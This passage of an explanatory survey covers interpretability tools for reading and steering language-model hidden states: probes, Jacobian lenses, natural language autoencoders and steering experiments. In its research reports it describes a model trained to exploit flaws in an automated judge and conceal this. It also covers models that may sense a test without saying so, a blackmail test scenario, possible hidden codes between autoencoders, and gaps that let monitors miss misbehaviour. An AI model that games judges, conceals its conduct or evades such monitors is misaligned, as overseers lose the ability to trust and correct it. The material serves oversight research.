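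The vector therefore influences the decision. But the researchers kept adding it while the model wrote its reasoning, so the flips don't prove that the state before the first token had already determined the decision.

These results are compatible with the chance-level forecasts for parity. A model can compare a request with a list of tools while it processes the prompt, but it needs written steps to count a long sequence. Many choices also remain open when the reasoning starts. In Kortukov and colleagues' experiments, between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and behaviour, led to both outcomes over ten attempts.

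### Answers the model could still have reached

When a model's output could still go either way, a single token can change the likely outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) found single tokens after which GPT-3.5's confidence in a final answer jumped from low to high. Kortukov and colleagues give an example in which a response had an estimated 70% chance of complying with a request if it opened with "Okay, so I need to", but 40% if it opened with "Alright, so I need to". Each estimate comes from only ten continuations, however, so the difference could easily be chance.

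Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, asked whether hidden states reflect the other answers a model could still reach. They had Llama-3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, write out a solution to each of ten multiple-choice maths problems. At every token of a solution, they sampled continuations, including some that began with a different token, and recorded how often each final answer came up. This sampling takes millions of tokens for a single solution. They then trained a probe to predict the distribution of final answers from the hidden state at each token.

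They scored the probe by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a forecast is from the true spread. If *o*ₐ is the true share of answer *a* and *q*ₐ is the forecast, it is

Σₐ *o*ₐ ln(*o*ₐ / *q*ₐ)

and a perfect forecast scores 0. The probe scored 0.11. If two answers were really equally likely, a forecast of 72% and 28% would score about the same. Always predicting the most common answer scored 0.85.

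As a text-only baseline, Zur and colleagues fed the same solutions to a different model, Gemma-2 2B, and trained a probe on its hidden states. Gemma's states reflect the meaning of the text but not what Llama was going to do next. This probe scored 0.19, so most of the information was available from the text, and Llama's states added some more. It is uncertain how much they added, because Gemma-2 2B is the smaller model and may have understood the maths less well, and because the researchers tested on held-out tokens rather than held-out problems.

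In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion without forecasting probes. They criticise such probes because a flexible one can learn patterns that the model doesn't represent. Instead, they compressed blocks of hidden states into a small set of codes and measured how much the codes for different parts of a computation had in common. The models retained information about correct continuations that they did not write. The states were informative further ahead on some tasks than on others. The method gives only averages over many texts, so it can't warn about a particular run.

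Steering may also work best while the model's answer is still undecided. One of Zur and colleagues' problems is about how a bookseller's profit changes with the price, and the correct answer is a 3% profit. Steering the model towards that answer worked fairly well until it wrote the word "loss" at token 114, but hardly worked afterwards. Across the tokens of this solution, steering tended to be more successful where the model was more likely to reach the correct answer without steering (correlation 0.57).

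### Prediction is not planning

The main objection to all these forecasts is that a probe may pick up information that the model is using for the present token and that happens to predict a later one. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could forecast its output many tokens ahead, although the task requires no planning.

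They therefore set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the representation must also cause it to write earlier words that lead up to that word (backward planning). Suppose a model has a representation of "Austin" while it processes "The capital of Texas". Removing that representation might stop the model from writing "Austin" later, which would meet the first condition. The example fails the second condition because the model would still write "is" first, since "is" fits any capital.

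To test either condition, researchers have to change the hidden state, which a probe can't do, and see what happens to the later word and the words before it. Rhyming couplets suit this well because the first line limits how the second can end but leaves the rest of it open.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the words leading up to the rhyme changed along with the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But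 they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) write in *What's the plan?* that outsiders can't reproduce the work because Anthropic hasn't released the model.

Hanna and Ameisen also looked for planning in five open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with planning over a single word. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to write "an" before the noun. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Switching off features for the coming noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying them where a model had failed to write "an" made that word much more likely.

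The evidence from couplets was weaker. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, this produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words before the rhyme changed too. To test whether those words had changed to prepare for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered line and had the model complete each, still pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme from either line. They concluded that the models planned the rhyme but mostly did not plan the words leading up to it.

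Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at a single token, usually the last word of the first line. When steered, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". The researchers then deleted the first line and the final word and had the unsteered model finish what was left. It supplied the new rhyme about as often as it supplied the original rhyme for lines written without steering, which suggests that the altered words led up to the new rhyme. The researchers found some planning even in the smallest models.

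The two groups ran different tests, which may explain part of the disagreement. The effect of steering at the last word of the first line is also ambiguous, because steering there may change a plan, or it may change the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with, which the model uses later.

Ma and Rui's experiments support the second explanation for most models. They ran a model on two versions of a line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", and copied a hidden state from one run into the other. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. But copying the state at the line break changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where copying the state at the last word of the first line worked well. Those two models evidently attend to that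 word when they produce the rhyme. The 63% is imprecise because the experiments used only five pairs of lines, but the contrast between the models is clear.

Someone who monitored Llama-3.1-70B at the line break could therefore forecast its rhyme correctly and still fail to change it by editing the state they had read. Accurate forecasts did not guarantee successful steering in the story experiments either. Probes forecast events most accurately in Gemma, but when Jung and colleagues steered it towards or away from changes between characters, both directions reduced the share of such events and often garbled the text. In OLMo, where the forecasts were less accurate, steering raised the share by 17 percentage points and lowered it by 24 at the second-highest strength.

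### What the forecasts leave out

In nearly all these experiments, the probe chose from a list the researchers had written in advance, such as two actions, a few possible answers or three types of event. Hidden states can also show errors and switches of language before they appear in the text, but someone has to define those categories first too. None of the experiments forecast the content of a long answer. For example, a probe might predict that a model will comply with a request for a program, but not what the program will do.

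Long agent runs are harder to forecast. Esakkiraja and colleagues forecast whether a model would call a tool, but not which file it would open or what it would do with the result. Since later steps also depend on web pages and error messages that the agent hasn't yet received, the practical approach is to make a new forecast before each action.

A forecast can help redirect a model's output even if it doesn't predict what the output will say. Kortukov and colleagues had the model draft several versions of its next sentence and kept the one after which their probe predicted the desired behaviour most strongly. This changed the models' behaviour with almost no loss of quality, and in gpt-oss-20b it worked on two behaviours where steering had failed. The method requires choosing the desired behaviour beforehand and training a probe for it.

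## Experiments that translate hidden states into words

Lenses and natural language autoencoders, unlike probes, let a reader look for anything unusual without deciding in advance what it might be. Lenses take very little compute to run. An autoencoder's descriptions can express much more than a lens's output, but they take longer to produce and sometimes contain false details.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

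The logit lens came first. It takes the matrix *W* that turns a model's last vector into token scores and applies it to a hidden state **h** from a middle layer:

scores = *W* norm(**h**)

where norm is a rescaling that the model normally performs just before this step. The method assumes that the middle layer represents concepts in the same directions as the last one. This holds fairly well late in the model but not earlier. On a question whose answer was the colour of Mars, the logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% of the model's depth.

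The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final output. On the Mars question, its top word was "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while "Mars" ranked lower or did not appear. This is of little use to a monitor, because the model is about to output "red" anyway and the readout doesn't show the step that led to it.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic measured which words a model becomes more likely to write, now or later, when its hidden state changes slightly.

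Let **h**(*l*, *t*) be the hidden state at layer *l* and token position *t*. A small change to it passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at position *t* and at later positions *t*′. For small changes, the relation is close to linear:

change in **h**(final, *t*′) ≈ *D* × change in **h**(*l*, *t*)

*D* is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit change in one number of the earlier vector. *D* differs between texts, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

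*J*ₗ = average of ∂**h**(final, *t*′) / ∂**h**(*l*, *t*) over all passages, all *t* and all *t*′ ≥ *t*

The Jacobian lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

scores = *W* norm(*J*ₗ **h**)

If *J*ₗ leaves the vector unchanged, this is the logit lens again.

Averaging separates what a state generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one particular text. Suppose moving the state in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.2 in each of 1,000 passages, and raises the score of "bicycle" by 2 in one passage and not at all in the others. The averages are 0.2 and 0.002, so the lens associates that direction with "spider".

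Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lens could reveal computation that a model doesn't write out. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. The model wrote only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in the lower readable layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

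The lens's readouts are clearest between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Above that range, they mostly show the next token. The researchers don't know why the readouts below it are so noisy. The model may not yet have formed concepts it could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian may be a poor approximation so far from the last layer.

They also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that required a known intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the other two on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. A Jacobian lens averaged over just ten passages was enough to beat both. But through most of the network, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. The researchers consider this an advantage because they designed the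 lens to show the steps before the output.

In October 2026, Anthropic described a refinement called the J++ lens. It discards clusters of hidden states, changes how derivatives pass backwards through the model (an idea from another variant, the R-lens), and filters out words that appear for no good reason. It performed better than both the R-lens and the original lens. It still uses a single matrix per layer, so it can replace the older lens without extra computation during a run.

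### What a list of words leaves out

The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. It gives "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis", because both words are more than one token. A person may guess the full word, but an automated filter looking for "blackmail" would not find it.

Gurnee and colleagues built two extensions to get around this. The template lens has a vector for each of about 12,700 common words, derived from passages that lead up to the word. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. However, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance. The oracle lens uses two additional trained models to produce short phrases. In a conversation about a painkiller overdose, its output included "this dosage be toxic" before the assistant had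 replied. It needs much more computation than the other lenses.

A list of words also lacks grammar. If "fake" ranks high, the model may be making up a result, or it may have recognised that somebody else made one up. The researchers saw the word in both situations, so a reader has to check the text to tell which applies.

Mentioning a concept can also put it in the readout. When a prompt named a topic without telling the model to think about it, the topic reached the top of the list in most trials. A monitor that flags the word "bomb" would therefore raise false alarms on history lessons. Telling the model to treat the topic as irrelevant pushed it well below that level, which suggests that models have some control over what the lens shows.

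The most serious gap is that some information affects the output without appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. Its prediction matched the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. Typically only about 25 of the lens's word vectors are active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in hidden states. The researchers therefore warn that a misbehaviour the model has practised often enough might not show up either, so an empty readout is not evidence that a run is safe.

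### Describing a hidden state in prose

A natural language autoencoder avoids the vocabulary limit by using a language model to translate hidden states into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study, one to describe hidden states and one to rebuild them.

The describing model receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to explain a vector. At one position in the prompt, the software replaces the usual token vector with the hidden state, rescaled to a suitable size. Without access to the original conversation, the model then writes four or five short passages about this one vector, under 500 tokens in total.

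The rebuilding model is a copy cut off at the layer the hidden state came from. It reads the description, and a final linear step turns its last vector into an estimate **ĥ** of the original state **h**. The loss is the squared distance between them, averaged over many states and descriptions:

loss = average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

Two untrained copies don't work, because the describing model has never received a middle-layer vector as input, so it writes nonsense. The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. They then trained the describing model to produce these lists from the hidden states, and the rebuilding model to produce the hidden states from the lists.

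The next stage is reinforcement learning. In each step, the describing model writes descriptions of a batch of hidden states, and the rebuilding model estimates each state from its description. Descriptions that lead to smaller errors get higher rewards, so the describing model becomes more likely to write similar ones. The rebuilding model learns to make better estimates from the same descriptions through ordinary regression. A penalty limits how far the describing model drifts from its starting point.

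The researchers measured progress by the share of variance recovered:

share = 1 − loss / average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²

where **h̄** is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect rebuilding scores 1. The first stage of training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be for someone who always guessed the average. The number doesn't indicate what is in the missing 30%, which could be grammatical detail or the one fact that a monitor needs.

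### Testing the descriptions

Since the training rewards only rebuilding the hidden state, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to test separately whether the descriptions are informative. They used five evaluations in which they knew what information a hidden state should contain, covering subjects that included text classification, hints in written reasoning and deliberate underperformance on safety grounds. For autoencoders trained on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, scores improved as the share of variance explained rose. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's rise from 83% to 86% on classification.

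These scores show that training helps, but they don't show that the hidden state is necessary, because a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five evaluations.

The two models could also develop a private code. If the describing model learned to encode information in, say, the order of its sentences, the rebuilding model could use it while a human reader saw only ordinary prose. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased it or translated it into French, and measured how well the rebuilding model did. Its performance dropped only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Rewriting a description to remove contradictions, or cutting it to two or three sentences, reduced performance much more, but those changes also remove ordinary information.

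So there is little sign of a code in these autoencoders. But some early runs without the first training stage degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce a code, so anyone who trains an autoencoder for longer would have to repeat the test.

The choice of layer can determine whether a description contains the important fact. The researchers studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit known flaws in an automated judge of its answers, and to conceal this. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned the judge's flaws. Those from an autoencoder for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the resulting habits but not the judge, so someone reading only these would not have learned the reason for the habits.

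### Confabulation

Descriptions often contain confabulations, most of them close to the passage's actual subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested which details a reader can trust by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the original text from each description and check them. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names, and the gap was larger for supposed quotations. A substantial share of all claims were false. That share stayed roughly flat during training, so longer training would not obviously reduce it, and the writing in the descriptions got steadily worse.

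The rebuilding model is only weakly useful for finding the errors. Deleting a true claim from a description usually increased the rebuilding error more than deleting a false one, as expected if false claims don't match the hidden state. But the difference was clear only on average, so the method can't show whether a particular claim is true.

Repetition is a better guide to whether a claim is true. The researchers produced descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. As a rule of thumb, they look for recurring themes and distrust isolated details. If nine of the ten descriptions mention deception and one names a victim, a reader following this rule would take the deception seriously but distrust the name.

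The researchers could test the rule only on claims about the text, which anyone can check against the original, but a monitor needs claims about what the model is planning or concealing, which have no original to check against. Neighbouring descriptions also aren't independent evidence, because the same describing model writes them all. If it tends to find suspicion or intent where there is none, it may repeat the mistake at every token. It also learned its style from Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would be attending to, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

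Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer a researcher's questions about a hidden state, can also give unreliable answers. When researchers built such oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by around 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Asking whether a model is being deceptive also suggests an answer, a problem that unprompted descriptions avoid.

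### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

If a model writes that it suspects a safety test, readers can allow for the possibility that it is behaving unusually well. But a model may not write down such a suspicion, and nobody can directly observe whether it represents its situation as a test, so there is no ground truth to check against.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by changing things that should make such awareness more or less likely, and checking whether their measurement rose or fell accordingly. Moving an unmarked thermometer from a fridge to a warm room is a similar test. It would show whether the thermometer responds to heat, but not how many degrees each movement represents.

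For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses, excluding tool calls, and produced a description for each token. A grading model judged whether each description indicated awareness of a test. A transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them, though this agreement doesn't show that the descriptions were true.

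The researchers compared 16 test suites with ordinary use, steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and had Claude rewrite test prompts to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a much simpler measure based on the Jacobian lens. The measure is the average log probability the lens assigns to "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar".

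| Change | Expected effect | Autoencoder | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suites instead of ordinary use | More awareness | Above 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 suites, against 4% of coding sessions | 12 of 16 suites scored above coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from test awareness | More or less awareness | As expected in all 6 suites | As expected in all 6 suites |
| More realistic prompts | Less awareness | Equal or lower in all 11 suites, several within noise | Lower in all 11 suites, clearly so in 8 |

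In seven of the ten suites above 5%, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, so someone reading only its text would have missed whatever the autoencoder picked up. The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because steering adds a representation of being tested directly to the hidden states, and a tool that reads those states should be able to find it. The realistic prompts are a better check because they change only what the model reads.

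The 4% for coding sessions comes from 2 of 50 transcripts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and a suite just above 5% doesn't clearly differ from ordinary use. Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions probably picked up that topic correctly, and the grading model mistook it for the model's view of its own situation.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model expresses in writing. In a scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the autoencoder found awareness less often than the model wrote about it. Sampling explains part of this. If awareness shows at 1% of the tokens in a long response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either, and the researchers can't yet explain that. They recommend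 using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

The two tools agree only moderately on individual tokens. Of about 94,000 readings from the start of Opus 4.6's turns in audit transcripts, the autoencoder method flagged 198 as aware. In a sample of those 198 and 594 others, the lens score ranked a flagged reading above an unflagged one 85% of the time. Because only about two readings per thousand are flagged, a monitor based on the lens score would pick out far more unflagged readings than flagged ones, unless its threshold were so strict that it missed many of the flagged ones.

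A developer could instead ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. That requires no access to hidden states, but the model might not work out the answer until asked, or might answer dishonestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the describing model has less room for new inferences because it receives one vector rather than the whole conversation. They note that linear probes might also detect unspoken awareness.

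### Reading during a run

For live use, the tools differ most in how much computation they need. The Jacobian lens needs one precomputed matrix per layer and a small calculation for each reading. A monitor that checks for a few chosen words needs even less, since it can compare the hidden state with only those words' vectors. But choosing the words in advance gives up the lens's main advantage over a probe. A sensible compromise is to check a short list of words automatically and show a person the full readout after an alarm.

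An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe each hidden state, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about 500,000 tokens. At the 80 tokens a second assumed earlier, one description takes about six seconds, during which the original model writes another 500 tokens. Keeping up would require writing about 500 descriptions at once. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, even when nobody is waiting for the result.

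Pausing an agent before each risky action makes the delay more manageable. Software could describe the last ten tokens in parallel in about six seconds, which is tolerable before a payment or a deletion. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 16 minutes to read all ten descriptions, so another model would have to read them first and pass on only the suspicious ones. Its errors would add to those of the autoencoder.

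The Jacobian lens, which needs less compute, sometimes works almost as well as an autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues had an automated investigator judge 18 claims about six transcripts, using one tool or the other. On four of the transcripts, it did about as well with the lens as with the autoencoder. On one of the others, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10.0 with the autoencoder, because the lens gave words such as "reward" and "rejected", which weren't specific enough to show whether the model suspected a test. The reference answers came from earlier autoencoder findings, so the comparison favours the autoencoder.

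Neither tool is accurate enough to halt runs by itself. The autoencoder flagged 4% of coding sessions. If a misconduct monitor falsely flagged runs at that rate, and 1 run in 10,000 involved misconduct, at most about 1 alarm in 400 would be correct. Nobody has published a comparable false alarm rate for misconduct in these experiments, and the real rate could be much higher or lower.

A reading can still justify a mild correction. In one case, descriptions of a model's hidden states referred to Russian long before the model answered an English message in Russian. An operator who saw repeated references to Russian could add a reminder to reply in English, which would do no harm if the reading was wrong. But it would be reckless to accuse a user of fraud because of a name in a single description.

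Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that autoencoders seemed to work well across finetuned versions of the same model, but they didn't study this carefully. Training a new autoencoder is slow; for Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable and that tools that do this were forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

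## Experiments that change hidden states to change the output

An operator who sees a problem in a hidden state could change the state instead of adding a reminder to the text, but this will work only if the model uses the part of the state that people can read. In some experiments, researchers redirected a model's answer with a small edit to one concept. In others, they couldn't correct errors that a probe had seemed to detect very accurately.

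### Adding a direction

Most steering methods add a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Steering replaces the hidden state **h** at one layer and token position with **h**′ = **h** + α**v**, where **v** is a direction and α sets the strength. The remaining layers then compute from **h**′. Researchers often obtain **v** by averaging the hidden states of examples that have some property and subtracting the average for examples that don't. It can also come from a probe's weights, a feature of a sparse autoencoder, or a lens's vector for a word. Researchers also have to choose which layers and tokens to change. If α is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the text turns to gibberish.

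A fair test of steering compares the chosen direction with random directions of the same length, because any large change to the hidden states alters some borderline answers, and a few wrong ones become right by chance. It also counts the correct answers that steering makes wrong, since an intervention that made a model say yes to everything would correct every wrong no. The test should also compare steering with prompting, because adding an instruction is much easier than changing hidden states.

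In an early comparison, prompting a model worked better overall than editing its hidden states. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and probes on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. To edit with a lens, they raised the score of a chosen word and converted the scores back into a hidden state. They made the task deliberately easy by using 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", which a model can answer while mentioning almost any topic. The lenses were better than the sparse autoencoders and probes at introducing simple topics. But editing often made the text less coherent.

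The models in that comparison are now old and small, so its results don't establish what newer tools can do. Steering would be most valuable when prompting fails because the model ignores the instruction.

### Editing a description

A natural language autoencoder can convert text into a hidden state, so people can make an edit in ordinary words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit. They took the description of the hidden state at the line break, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt a state from each version. They then added the difference **Δ** between the two rebuilt states to the original:

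**h**′ = **h** + α‖**h**‖ **Δ** / ‖**Δ**‖

In this version, α is the size of the change relative to the length of **h**. When α was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One altered line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled.

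The experiment tested whether the description captured something that influences the output, and the result suggests that it did. It wasn't meant to beat other methods, since a prompt asking for a mouse would also put one in the poem. The choice of layer probably matters as well. Replacing the whole state with the rebuilt one, instead of adding the difference, had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used an autoencoder for the layer at which earlier work had located the rhyme plan.

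Since the edited description contained "mouse", the steering may have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a token at the end of the formula and steered at that token alone. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, and it never gave anything other than a number. The edit doesn't mention any odd number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the rule.

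That experiment is too fragile to show that an operator could rely on such edits. Small changes to the prompt affected whether the model favoured even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour on Anthropic's public service. The experiment's success rates appear only in a graph.

### Swapping one concept for another

The Jacobian lens has a vector for every token in the vocabulary, so researchers can also use it to exchange two concepts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the original concept's vector **v**ₛ and the replacement's vector **v**ₜ a hidden state contains, then exchanged the two amounts. If the amounts are *c*ₛ and *c*ₜ, the operation is the same as

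**h**′ = **h** + (*c*ₛ − *c*ₜ)(**v**ₜ − **v**ₛ)

If a state contains 8 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", swapping them removes 7 units of "spider" and adds 7 of "ant". The strength of the change depends on how strongly the original concept is present, so nobody has to choose it by trial and error.

The researchers swapped the unspoken middle step in 50 questions like the one about the spider's legs. The answer that matched the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is fairly strong evidence that the model used the concept, since a random disturbance might produce a wrong number of legs but would rarely produce the number for an ant. The swaps also took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer itself, so the "spider" vector probably didn't change the output just because it contained some of the answer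 "8".

The researchers tested whether a single swap works across different questions by replacing "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. They did the same with other countries, months, animals and number words. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present. Under the formula, the swap changes almost nothing when *c*ₛ is barely larger than *c*ₜ, which may partly explain these failures.

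A concept can also be readable in the hidden states but affect only some of the model's behaviour. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked for the currency used before the euro, it changed from the peseta to the franc. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when the passage contained a French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

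The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all these tasks, so someone who saw "Spanish" couldn't tell from the reading alone whether changing it would redirect the output. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that the swap didn't affect "automatic". A heavily trained behaviour might likewise continue after an operator edits the concept that seems to describe it.

### Missed medical hazards

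*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) suggests a large gap between detecting a model's errors and correcting them. The researchers had two models assess 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Physicians had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard requiring action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged 65 of the 144, although a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

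The researchers then tried to make both models, Qwen and Steerling-8B, flag the hazards they had missed. Steerling-8B passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that people can set by hand. For Qwen, they either set features of a sparse autoencoder or added to its hidden state the difference between the average hidden state for flagged hazards and the average for missed ones.

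| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 spoiled |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 spoiled |
| Qwen, difference vector at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported at this layer |
| Qwen, difference vector at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | None at this strength |

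In Steerling-8B, switching off random concepts corrected more errors than switching off hazard-related ones, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. The two difference vectors for Qwen differ mainly in the layer, although the researchers count them as separate methods. The better one would raise the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 of 144.

This improvement was probably not luck. At a tenth of the final strength, steering corrected five errors and spoiled five correct detections, while a random direction corrected seven and spoiled seven. At half the final strength, steering corrected ten more than it spoiled, while a random direction corrected three and spoiled nine. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at the final strength.

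Even so, 19 corrections may overstate the benefit. The researchers computed the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so it may work less well on new cases. They also don't report how steering affected the 256 harmless cases, 40 of which Qwen had wrongly flagged without steering. A vector that made the model recommend urgent care more often would correct some missed hazards but also send more healthy people to hospital.

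Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the probe's AUROC of 98.2% and the 45% of hazards that Qwen flagged. The actual gap is probably smaller. AUROC doesn't measure the share of hazards caught at a particular alarm threshold, so a fair comparison requires choosing a threshold for the probe and counting the hazards it catches.

The probe may also have learned to recognise where the text came from. One of the researchers, a physician, wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients' records. A classifier that used only the source, calling every physician-written case hazardous, would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe's AUROC was 0.982, so the source can't explain everything. But the probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, where hidden states contain little more than the individual words. Much of its success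 may therefore come from vocabulary and style rather than from a medical judgement that the model had reached and failed to act on. Testing the probe only on physician-written cases would help to settle this.

The main results also understate how many hazards Qwen detected. Basu and colleagues counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase from a list, such as "call your doctor". The list left out equivalent advice addressed to the care coordinator, such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list, Qwen's measured detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. They argue that the flaw affects steered and unsteered answers equally, but some of the 19 corrections may still have been only changes of wording.

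The sparse autoencoder's complete failure is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general. The researchers trained one with 16,384 features on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four tokens per feature. On average, 1,455 features were active on each token instead of only a few. A software fault is also possible. Replacing hidden states with an imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least some answers, but the intervention produced no corrections and spoiled no detections, even with random features.

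The study still shows that an accurate probe doesn't necessarily provide a good way to correct a model. In this case, correction inside the model may not be necessary, because software could use the probe's warning to send a case to a nurse. Basu and colleagues suggest a similar use. Anyone relying on the probe would first need to retrain and test it on hazardous and harmless cases from the same source.

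### Wrong answers to trivia questions

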